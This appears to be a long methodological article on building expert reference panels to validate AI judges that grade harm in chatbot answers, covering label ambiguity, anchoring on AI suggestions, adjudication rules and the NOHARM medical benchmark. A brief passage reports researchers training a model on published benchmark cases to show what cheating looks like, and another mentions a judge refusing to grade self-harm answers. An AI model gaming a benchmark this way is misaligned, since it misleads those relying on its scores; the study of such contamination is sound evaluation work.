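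The researchers treat a human label as the result of three steps. A rater who reads an item carefully has a set of one or more labels they would accept. Lapses of attention can change that set. A form that allows only one answer then makes the rater choose one label from it. The researchers write this as O = F(Eθ*), where θ* is the share of raters who hold each set of acceptable labels, E is the effect of lapses, F is how raters choose one label from a set, and O is the distribution of labels that the team sees. Very different values of θ* can produce the same O, so the team can't tell firm views from nearly random choices unless it also knows something about E and F.

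Scoring against single labels can rank a worse judge above a better one. In an invented set of 100 answers, 60 are clear. For the other 40, the annotators would accept either "harmful" or "harmless", but they pick "harmless" when the form allows only one label. Judge X gets all 60 clear answers right and would also accept either label on the other 40, but it picks "harmful" when it has to choose. Judge Y gets 20 of the clear answers wrong and picks "harmless" on all 40 of the others. X scores 60% and Y scores 80%, although Y made all the real mistakes.

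In the first version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on rating the toxicity of online comments. The model that common validation methods selected performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow for several correct labels. The remedy is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "could be either" and tell them when to use it. A panel of experts can do this as easily as a crowd can, so borderline answers are no reason to give up an expert reference.

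### Matching the reference to the question

The team can settle part of the dispute by deciding what its graders should do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one view set out in the instructions, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the instructions or that the instructions are unclear.

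Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
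| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for feelings did. A team that asks graders to "grade the harm" and defines each level in one line will probably also collect personal opinions, even if it believes the graders are applying a standard. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply the same rules consistently, but not that the rules are right.

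An expert reference suits questions about consequences and about whether an answer breaks a written policy. Popular opinion doesn't determine whether waiting after an overdose can damage the liver, and a pharmacist is more likely to know than a crowd worker. A policy has an author and a text, so trained graders can check an answer against it.

The graders should also record which rule each label is based on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't do this. Without a record, nobody can tell whether a grader applied the policy or a personal opinion.

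This reply has limits. Someone has to choose the view that a policy encodes, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. Even long guidelines leave gaps, which graders fill with personal judgement. Questions about consequences also involve value judgements, such as whether a small chance of death is worse than a near-certain week of illness. And the people who know the consequences best aren't always professionals, which is a reason to choose a different panel rather than take a crowd's majority vote. For example, someone with agoraphobia may know better than a safety engineer how a list of outdoor dangers affects a person who fears going out.

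For questions about offence, the reference should be the share of a defined population that objects, and the AI judge's task is to predict that share. If the team wants to know whether people will find an answer demeaning, only those people's reactions can settle it, and no expert can overrule them. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the proportion of workers who labelled a comment an attack predicted even the majority label better than classifiers trained on the majority label alone.

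Röttger and colleagues estimate that measuring a distribution well takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite a project that recruited 641 people to label just 15 examples. The team must also decide whose views count and what share of objections makes an answer unacceptable. Guerdan and colleagues treat that cut-off as a policy decision that the team can't derive from the data.

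Many answers raise both kinds of question. For example, advice to a blind cook can be both dangerous and pitying. A single grade for "harm" would mix a fact about the risk of burns with a reaction to tone. Using two grades, each with its own reference, avoids this.

| Question | Reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model follows the annotators most closely? | Majority of the annotators | Unfair to models if annotators are scored too |
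| Would the model do as well as one more annotator? | Leave-one-out | Keeps shared misconceptions |
| How many annotators is the model worth? | Split panel | Keeps shared misconceptions, needs many labels |
| Who judges consequences or applies a policy better? | Separate expert panel | Depends on the panel's knowledge and the policy |
| Do severe grades predict actual harm? | Later outcome | Misses most harm, affected by luck |
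| Does the model catch a known type of error? | Planted errors | Often easier than real errors |
| Will people find the answer offensive? | Distribution of views | Depends on whose views count |

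## Building an expert reference for harm grades

A separate expert panel is a fair reference only if its members share a definition of harm and grade independently of one another and of the AI judge. Suppose the team from the earlier example asks clinical pharmacists to grade 1,000 chatbot answers about medicines. The team should define harm and each grade, choose experts who know that kind of harm, pilot the scale, collect independent grades, combine them, measure the panel's reliability, and then lock the result away. Following this order saves work, because the pharmacists have to start again if the definition changes halfway through.

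### Defining harm and each grade

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that give sound medical advice in English also do so in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five small models that run on ordinary computers and one frontier model answered matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Each question had a point the answer had to make and a list of things it must not say, such as recommending chloroquine for malaria. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored all 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines, without seeing each other's scores.

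The raters agreed on whether a response was harmful in 82.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.22. Both raters judged most responses harmless, so they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. The published figures imply that the first rater flagged about 26 responses as harmful and the second only four or five.

Nearly all of the 22 disagreements concerned garbled or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies, such as a child with malaria who couldn't drink. The first rater judged the replies by their consequences, because a parent who gets no usable advice may not take the child to hospital. The second judged them by their content, and a garbled reply contains no dangerous instruction. The scoring rules allowed both interpretations.

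The study's result depends on which flags are used. The small models' rate of harmful Hausa responses was 38% with the original flags, but it would be below 10% with the second rater's flags alone. Gabriel and colleagues then wrote a rule that failing to convey the urgent action in an emergency counts as harm, even if the reply is garbled, but a garbled reply to an ordinary question doesn't. When they applied this rule to the 22 disputed responses, the rate became 25%.

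These adjudicated labels don't prove that the raters were reliable, because settling every disagreement guarantees high agreement afterwards. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of their harm labels is still 0.22. They also wrote the rule after seeing the disagreements and applied it only to those 22 responses, so any harmful reply that both raters had missed kept its label. To show that the rule works, two new raters would have to apply it independently to fresh responses.

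The pharmacists need a similar rule before they start. The World Health Organization's harm classes describe what has already happened to a patient, whereas the panel has to predict what an answer might cause. A workable instruction would be: "Grade the worst outcome you could reasonably expect if an adult with the stated problem followed this answer and sought no other advice. Leaving out a necessary warning or referral counts as harm."

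The instruction also has to separate severity from likelihood. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages, scoring separately how severe any harm would be and how likely it was. The two scores correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished between them.

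An expert reference needs to state whether a higher score means more harm or less. In that paper's methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in its results section a higher harm score means more harm. One psychiatrist's average severity score of 4.73 could therefore mean that the responses were nearly harmless or very dangerous.

### Matching the experts and piloting the scale

Agreement among graders doesn't show that they have the right knowledge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, clinicians helped write the criteria for judging chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, and the human raters who applied them agreed substantially. But the paper lists using domain experts as raters as future work, so its consensus shows how consistently other people applied the clinicians' criteria.

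Grading some harms requires more than one kind of expertise. The Hausa ratings required both clinical knowledge and the ability to read Hausa, but the raters had no clinical qualification. Pharmacists can judge doses and interactions in the answers about medicines, but the team should add an emergency physician or a toxicologist for overdoses.

Experts should also come from more than one employer. The six clinicians who rated the VERA-MH conversations had 8 to 21 years of experience, but all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, as did Bentley and colleagues. Clinicians who work together may share habits that an outside clinician would question, and they may have an interest in the result.

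The panel should then grade perhaps 50 practice answers that won't appear in the final set, compare grades and rewrite any instruction that caused confusion. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the examples they see. This drift improves the instructions during practice, but during the real grading it would mean that the panel had judged the first and last answers by different standards.

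In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017, published in *Ophthalmology* in 2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The protocol recommended referral if there were fatty deposits within one disc diameter of the centre of the retina, but some specialists used a limit of two. They resolved the discrepancy only when they discussed their grades, so the researchers had to leave the independent grades for that condition out of their later analyses. A pilot might have prevented this loss of data.

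Practice doesn't remove every disagreement. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues still disagreed widely after a 90-minute training session with practice ratings and group discussion. When rating whether a chatbot made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave high scores only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient one gave a 4, so an average of 3 would represent neither view.

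Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences come from incompatible clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't resolve. That seems too pessimistic for this item, because a written rule on whether the reminder is compulsory would settle most of the disagreement. The rule would make the grades consistent but not necessarily right, so the team would have to defend it openly. If the experts can't agree on a rule, the team should report results against each view separately.

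### Grading before seeing the AI's grades

Each expert should grade alone, without knowing which chatbot wrote the answer or what grade the AI judge gave it. Experts who are shown the AI judge's grade and asked to correct it tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to tag 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 in New York with any of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers tagged each quotation, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some workers got no help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested tags as plain text, as text that disclosed the suggestions came from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form.

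Without help, the majority of workers chose only 40% of the tags GPT-4 had suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, the figure rose to 81–87%, depending on how the form presented them. All five workers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's tags without help and with 38% when the form highlighted them.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look far more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored the model with F1, which combines the share of its tags that are correct with the share of correct tags it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The same GPT-4 tags had an F1 of 0.47 against the tags of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen the suggestions as text. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama model's suggestions, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

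The contamination may also raise the scores of other models that tag similarly to the one that made the suggestions. When the researchers treated GPT-4's tags as correct, Llama scored 0.62, well above its score against unaided people's tags.

The workers reported more confidence in their answers, but they didn't work faster or do better on questions that checked their understanding. The themes were open to interpretation, and the workers weren't experts. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions better.

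Evidence from radiology suggests that experts resist wrong AI suggestions better than inexperienced readers do, but can still be misled by them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers simulated the system and made it wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict how often experts would go wrong in practice.

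Recruiting experts who distrust AI wouldn't solve the problem. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions data. Those with a negative view of AI changed more of its output, including entries that were already right, while those with a favourable view left more of its errors uncorrected.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that reducing a long answer to a single score without guidance is hard, and that experts asked to do it will grade inconsistently. The panel can get guidance without using a model. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians a form with 30 specific, defined items, and the most serious item that applied determined the rating. Similarly, the pharmacists could list the facts that a safe reply to each question must contain before they read any answers.

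### When the reference shares the model's errors

Anchoring does more damage than ordinary mistakes by the panel, because it makes the reference wrong on the same answers as the AI judge. Suppose the 1,000 answers are labelled only as harmful or harmless, and the reference is wrong on 50 of them. The AI judge and a human grader outside the panel are each right on 800. The judge makes all 50 of the reference's errors, while the human's errors are unrelated to them.

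The judge gets credit for its 800 correct labels and for the 50 errors it shares with the reference, so it scores 85%. The human scores only 77%, as did the equally accurate independent graders in the earlier example, where the reference was also right 95% of the time.

An independent human would have to be right on about 89% of the answers to match the judge's score of 85%. Someone who noticed every error in the reference, but was right on only 800 answers overall, would score lowest, at 75%. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) warns of this effect in studies of people who label medical images with AI help. If the reference misses the same abnormalities as the AI, people who rightly distrust the AI lose marks. The study therefore takes its reference from independent radiologists.

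Hiding the AI judge's grades from the panel prevents anchoring, but the panel and the judge can still share errors, for example if both learned from the same outdated guideline. Experts from different backgrounds are more likely to notice such an error than experts from the same department.

### Combining the grades

The rule for combining grades determines how readily the reference records severe harm. Suppose three experts grade each answer independently, and severe is the highest grade. Each expert recognises a severe answer 80% of the time and wrongly grades a moderate answer as severe 10% of the time.

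| Rule | Severe answers that get "severe" | Moderate answers that get "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| All three must say "severe" | 51.2% | 0.1% |
| Majority or median | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Most severe grade counts | 99.2% | 27.1% |

With three experts, the median is the same as the majority grade whenever at least two of them agree. If all three differ, the median is the middle grade, so none, moderate and severe give moderate. The median works less well with two experts because it can be a grade neither chose, such as moderate when one chose mild and the other severe. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a comparison of portable eye cameras, used two graders per image, added a third when the two disagreed about whether disease was present, and took the median of the two or three grades as the reference.

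Requiring experts to be unanimous produces labels that are hard to dispute but leaves out borderline cases. *MHSafeEval* uses the replies that both of its experts called harmful as a "conservative gold standard". Such a set can test whether an AI judge catches obvious harm, but not how it handles cases where experts disagree. *First, do NOHARM* keeps disputed cases but lowers their grade.

Taking the most severe grade suits a screening tool that must miss as little as possible, but only if every item has the same number of graders. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, one clinician graded all 259 recommendations and a second graded only 114. They disagreed on about 25, and the more severe grade was used. The other 145 had no second grade that could raise the first, so they were more likely to end up with a low grade.

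Unlike voting, adjudication involves trying to find out why graders disagreed. In some studies, a senior expert makes the final decision. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and a consultant with at least 14 years of experience decided whenever they weren't unanimous. In other studies, the original graders discuss the case until they agree.

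Krause and colleagues compared grades reached by discussion with grades set by majority vote. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs on a five-point scale from no disease to the most advanced form. They discussed every disagreement, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until they reached consensus. Discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, raising 97 of them. Of the 210 photographs that the specialists finally graded as moderate or worse, the majority vote had placed 25 (11.9%) below moderate.

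These figures count as errors only if the discussion led to the right answers, which the study assumes. The causes of disagreement make this assumption plausible. A specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which a majority of three other ophthalmologists differed from the adjudicated grade. The most common cause, in 69 cases, was that the majority had missed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Someone who has seen such a bulge can point it out to the others. Similarly, if only one of three pharmacists knows that an antibiotic interacts dangerously with a patient's blood thinner, a vote would discard that knowledge, but in a discussion the pharmacist could share it.

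The choice of reference also affected how much the researchers' algorithm seemed to have improved. They scored an older version and the new one on how reliably each ranked photographs with moderate or worse disease above the others. The score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority grades, and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the adjudicated grades.

Krause and colleagues report that the algorithm performed about as well as both ophthalmologists and retina specialists. Only the comparison with ophthalmologists is fair, because the retina specialists helped to set the reference.

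In a discussion, unlike a vote, a senior or confident member can sway the others without being right. The panel should therefore keep every original grade, and anyone who changes a grade should write down why. Working remotely may reduce the pressure. *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) compared in-person meetings with an online system in which specialists reviewed disputed images in turn until they agreed.

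Adjudicating every disagreement is slow. For harm grades, a reasonable compromise is to use the median when the experts differ by one level and nobody chose "severe", and to discuss all other disagreements. This reserves discussion for cases in which one expert may have seen a danger that the others missed.

### Measuring the panel's reliability and error

The team should calculate reliability from the grades experts gave before any discussion. It should also calculate it separately for each kind of harm, because a good average can hide poor agreement on the cases that matter most. Jafari and colleagues found that their psychiatrists differed from the group mean by an average of 0.60 points on responses about suicide, compared with 0.46 on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

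The ratings' overall reliability was also low. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters, was 0.27 across all eight scales and between 0.09 and 0.30 on individual scales. Grades this unreliable can't support fine distinctions between an AI judge and a person.

Graders' standards can also shift during a long project. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. They also rotated the clinicians so that the same three didn't always grade together. Rare labels are another problem because they depress kappa. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, some labels applied to about 5% of responses and others to about 90%. The study therefore reports a second agreement coefficient, which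 was 0.69 for its three clinicians, compared with a kappa of 0.64.

Experts who grade consistently can still make the same mistakes. To estimate the panel's error, a second group of experts, at least as qualified as the first, should regrade a sample of answers without seeing the original grades. The sample must include answers on which the first panel was unanimous, because shared mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed there.

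Suppose the pharmacists were unanimous on 800 of the 1,000 answers and split on 200. The second group regrades all 200 split answers and finds 30 errors in the combined grades. It also regrades 100 of the unanimous answers, chosen at random, and finds two errors, which suggests about 16 among all 800. The estimated total is therefore 46 errors, or 4.6%. Checking only the split answers would have given 3%. Because two errors in 100 is a small count, the true figure could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%.

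This estimate treats the second group as correct. If both groups are wrong on 5% of answers, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 9.5%, so counting every disagreement as the first panel's error nearly doubles its estimated error rate. If they share a misconception, the estimate will be too low. The team can use the result to correct the scores it reports, as long as it states which assumption it made.

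*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), which compared an algorithm with local graders in Thailand's eye-screening programme, checked agreed cases in a similar way. Specialists adjudicated an image if the two disagreed and either had graded the disease as moderate or worse. For most of the images on which they agreed, the agreed grade became the reference, so a mistake they shared counted as correct for both. To see how often this happened, specialists also adjudicated 1,250 randomly chosen agreed images. The agreed grade matched the adjudicated one on whether disease was moderate or worse 96.3% of the time.

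### What one expert can support

A team that can afford only one expert, such as a pharmacist, can have that person check answers against a written dose limit, write the list of required facts, or flag answers for a larger panel to examine. The pharmacist can also regrade a sample some weeks later to show how consistent their grades are. The team can then report how closely an AI judge matches that pharmacist, and whether non-experts match the pharmacist more or less closely.

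One expert's grades can't show whether other experts would agree. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the most lenient psychiatrist gave chatbots an average of 3.8 out of 5 for how clearly they stated their limits, and the strictest gave 2.1. The result of a safety test that relied on one of them would have depended heavily on which one it used. A single expert also misses more cases than a panel. In the study by Krause and colleagues, retina specialists working alone each found between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, compared with 88% for their majority vote.

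### Locking the reference

Before the AI judge grades anything, the team should save a dated copy of the instructions, the original grades, the rule for combining them and the final grades. Someone outside the development team should hold this copy and give the developers only the judge's scores. The developers can tune the judge on a separate set of answers that the panel has graded. *DistressBench* chose its three AI judges by comparing them with the clinicians' labels, then reported how well the chosen judges matched the same clinicians, so some of that agreement may come from the selection.

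The lock also has to cover later corrections. When an AI judge disagrees with the panel, the developers may ask the experts to look again, and sometimes the experts will find that the judge was right. But if the experts revisit only the disagreements, every change either raises the judge's score or leaves it the same, because nobody looks for answers on which the judge and the panel are both wrong. For a fair review, the team should mix the disagreements with randomly chosen answers on which the judge and the panel agree, without telling the experts which are which. The team should also publish the score against the original reference alongside any corrected score.

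## Setting up the comparison between model and experts

Once the reference is locked, the AI judge and the comparison group have to take the same test. Suppose the team recruits ten pharmacists who weren't on the panel and asks them and the AI judge to grade the 1,000 answers about medicines. If the pharmacists and the AI judge see different material or follow different rules, a gap between their scores could come from those differences rather than from their judgement.

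Published comparisons often leave out details that readers need to judge them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that AI companies' reports sometimes claim a model scored "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. In their reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, they ask developers to describe who the humans were, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. They also ask for the exact model version, the number of runs and what result would overturn the conclusion. The standard covers only reporting, so a study can meet it in full and still describe an unfair comparison.

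### The same task for both sides

The pharmacists and the AI judge should see the same question, the same chatbot answer and the same facts about the patient. If the pharmacists can look up interactions in a drug reference, the judge should have access to it too, or the team should report the difference.

The instructions given to people and to an AI judge can differ in ways that are easy to miss. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Five people compared each scripted reply with an alternative, usually from a language model, and rated how closely their content matched from 1 to 5. Their instructions capped the rating at 3 if the alternative included everything in the scripted reply but was wordier. The AI judge's prompt didn't mention this cap, so the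 judge could follow its instructions, give such a reply a 5, and still disagree with the people.

One of the judge's yes/no prompts asked whether the replies contained the same information. Another asked whether the reply seemed natural and human, and also requested an explanation. The judge's correlation with people's content ratings was 0.40 with the first prompt and 0.23 with the second. The change of question could account for the drop, so the result doesn't show that asking for explanations makes a judge worse.

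A fair test should use the same definition of harm, rules for borderline cases and scale for the model and the experts, but giving the model the human instructions word for word may not work best. When Subasic and colleagues did this, the correlation for content was 0.36, compared with 0.40 for prompts written for the judge, and they dropped the human instructions from further analysis. The developers can choose the wording that suits the model, as long as they use practice answers to choose it.

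The scoring rule should cover missing grades. A pharmacist may skip an answer they feel unsure about, and a model may refuse to grade one that describes self-harm. If the team drops only the answers the model refused to grade, it removes some of the model's hardest cases. Counting every missing grade as an error, for both the pharmacists and the model, avoids this.

The comparison group must also match the claim the team wants to make. Grades from trainees or tired specialists can't support the claim that an AI judge grades as well as an experienced hospital pharmacist. To limit fatigue, ten pharmacists could each grade 300 of the 1,000 answers, which would give every answer three human grades.

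### A reference answer shown to the judge

Some AI judges receive a correct answer to the user's question, such as a pharmacist's reply to a question about paracetamol, along with the chatbot answer they have to grade. Papers often call the correct answer a reference answer, or simply a reference, but the reference used to score the judge is the panel's grade for the chatbot's answer. The judge must never see that grade.

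*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured how much a reference answer helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. They found that 15 of the GPT-4-written reference answers to the benchmark questions were wrong or inconsistent, and corrected them by hand. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human verdicts on whether it was correct.

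Five of the models also acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw two responses to a question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the human verdicts, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself.

| Reference answer shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
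| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and it did worse when given its own wrong answer. Giving it a human-written answer removed most of the problem. The judges all date from 2024, and newer models can probably answer more of these questions, but the same weakness could appear on harder ones. In a test of harm grading, a judge that can't identify an antibiotic's interaction with a blood thinner is unlikely to detect that a chatbot failed to mention it.

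A reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. When the judges graded single responses to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, their kappa was 0.46 without a reference answer, 0.69 with a human-written one, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer, which people had checked. It fell to 0.21 with human-written answers that contained deliberate errors.

These results don't show how judges compare with people who have the same information. The people who gave the verdicts could see the reference answers, so a judge without one was at a disadvantage. In the finance part of the study, the professionals who wrote the reference answers also marked the responses. If one of their answers was wrong, they and a judge that relied on it could make the same mistake, which would raise the judge's agreement with them.

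The pharmacists' team could avoid both problems by asking someone outside the panel to list the facts a safe reply must contain. It should then give the list to both the AI judge and the comparison group, or to neither.

### Choosing which answers to include

A random sample of chatbot answers may contain few severe ones. If 3% of the 1,000 answers are severe, a judge that never uses the grade "severe" still correctly identifies whether an answer is severe 97% of the time. With 30 severe answers, each one the judge misses lowers its detection rate by more than three percentage points.

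The team can add severe answers, but it shouldn't use the AI judge under test to find them, because that would select answers the judge already rates as severe. User complaints or questions about high-risk drugs are better sources.

Adding severe answers also changes some results, such as how often a "severe" grade is right. Suppose a judge catches 90% of severe answers and wrongly grades 5% of the others as severe. If half the test answers are severe, about 95% of its "severe" grades are correct. If only 3% are severe, as in normal use, about 36% are correct. The team should therefore reweight the results to match the normal mix before it reports how often a "severe" grade is right.

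Researchers often drop items on which people disagree, because those items have no clear label to score against. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of cases on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. The UPHELD results show how much easier a test can become when only undisputed items remain:

| Agreement among the five people | Human agreement | AI judge, five-point scale | AI judge, yes/no |
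|---|---|---|---|
| Two chose the winning label | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four chose it | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five chose it | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

About a quarter of the items were unanimous. A study that kept only those would report 0.93 for the yes/no judge. If the other items were split equally between the first two rows, the average for the whole set would be about 0.82. UPHELD measures dialogue quality, so the drop could be larger or smaller for harm grades.

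The table also shows why the judge and the people need to use the same scale. The judge falls below the human figure in every row when it rates on five points, but exceeds it in two of the three rows when it answers yes or no. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, compared with four on a five-point scale. The people also have an advantage because their own votes helped decide the winning label.

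A held-out panel removes that advantage, but excluding the answers the panel disagreed on can still change who scores higher. Suppose the panel was unanimous on 800 of the 1,000 answers and settled the other 200 by discussion. The AI judge matches the panel on 92% of the unanimous answers and 60% of the disputed ones, while the outside pharmacists match it on 90% of the unanimous answers and 75% of the disputed ones. The judge leads by two points on the unanimous answers alone, but the pharmacists lead by 87.0% to 85.6% over all 1,000.

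The team should therefore keep the disputed answers and report them separately as well as in the total.

### Repeated runs and a fixed prompt

A language model may grade the same answer differently each time it runs. Suppose a judge grades a severe answer "severe" in three of five runs. The majority vote is correct, but someone who runs the judge once would miss the danger 40% of the time. If users will rely on a single run, the team should report the average score of single runs. Krumdick and colleagues took the majority of five runs for each verdict, which would give a judge an unfair advantage over individual experts who each graded once.

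Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but they don't replace a varied set of cases. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*, the medical safety benchmark, presents each of its 100 cases in the original form and ten altered forms, making 1,100 items. Results for different forms of the same case are strongly related (intraclass correlation 0.5 to 0.85), so by the usual formula for clustered data, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. The researchers allow for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate the uncertainty.

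Before anyone opens the reference, the team should record the model version, its settings, the full prompt and the rule for reading a grade from the model's output. If the developers change any of these after seeing the scores, they need new answers for the final test.

### How NOHARM compares models with physicians

*First, do NOHARM* meets several of these conditions, but it tests medical advice, not harm grading. Its cases come from real consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice about a patient. Models and physicians write a management plan for each case. The harm grades for the recommendations all come from the expert panel.

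The panel has 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists. They rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Each action got three independent ratings, 12,747 in all. The physicians used a nine-point scale that covers both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of omitting a right one.

The researchers report that the raters' scores were concordant for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. They count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as concordant, but only a rating above 7 means that leaving out the action would do at least moderate harm. Concordant raters can therefore still disagree about severity. Since "severe" requires unanimity, one dissenting rater is enough to lower the grade.

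A language model grader checks which of the listed actions a plan recommends. The main score weights mild, moderate and severe harm in the ratio 1:8:24. If a case has one action that would be severely harmful to omit, two that would be moderately harmful to omit and four that would be mildly harmful to omit, the total weight is 44. A plan that includes everything except the action weighted 24 covers 20 of the 44, or 45%. A plan with just that action and one of the two weighted 8 covers 32, or 73%. Recommending harmful actions lowers the score through its other component, precision.

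In the 2026 version, plans contained at least one severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. The researchers caution that these rates apply to a selected set of cases and don't predict how often patients would be harmed in practice.

The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the published cases with the expert recommendations and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main comparison showed this pattern.

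### What the physicians' results show

The first version of the study compared the models with ten internal medicine physicians on 30 of the cases. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points above the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points below them. The average model scored 15.6 points above the physicians on completeness, the share of cases in which a plan included every highly appropriate action.

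That comparison had two weaknesses. The researchers picked the best of 31 models after seeing the results, which favours a model that was lucky on those cases. They had also chosen the cases by how well the average model did on them, taking the best, worst and median case in each specialty. The 2026 version uses all 100 cases for both models and physicians.

It also has a much larger comparison group of 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and medical references but no AI, for two they had an assistant running GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. This gave 202 plans for each condition. The physicians' instructions were nearly identical to one of the prompts given to the models, except that the prompt also set a length of 200 or 500 words. The same automated grader scored both the physicians and the models. The physicians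 took part in April 2026 and the researchers didn't publish any cases until June, so the physicians couldn't have looked up the answers.

The study reports that AI assistance reduced harm. Its results also suggest that the physicians had knowledge the assistant lacked, because their plans would have scored higher than the assistant alone if they had added all of its recommendations.

When the researchers compared the physicians with the models, they grouped the plans by whether the physician had actually used AI. Physicians who chose to use it may differ from those who didn't, and the researchers describe their analysis by actual use as exploratory. The 202 plans from the condition without AI are the cleaner comparison for a model working alone.

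### Testing the design

The comparison is fair only if the 101 physicians weren't also on the panel. The paper doesn't explicitly rule out an overlap, but one is unlikely. The researchers recruited through social media and the mailing lists of academic medical centres, and all the participants worked in general fields, such as internal, family or emergency medicine. Of the 29 panel members, 23 were specialists. Even if the other six had all taken part, they would have written just 36 of the 606 plans.

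The list of possible actions is a more serious concern. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, which a physician, with the help of two models, reduced to 4,249. Some of those eight models were also among the models tested in the first version. If a physician recommends something useful that none of the models proposed, the plan gets no credit for it. A physician can also avoid a penalty for a mistake that no model would make. The list could therefore favour either side, but it reflects the models' habits better than the physicians'. The researchers could check this by asking other physicians to write plans, adding any new actions to the list and having the panel rate them.

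The strict scoring of omissions may also favour the models. In the first version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, and a long plan is less likely to leave something out. A model can easily write 500 words, whereas a busy physician may order one test and decide on the next after seeing the result. The benchmark allows only one reply, so it can count that second test as an omission. The researchers found that penalising long answers hardly changed the ranking of the models, but this doesn't show whether the penalty would narrow a gap between models and physicians.

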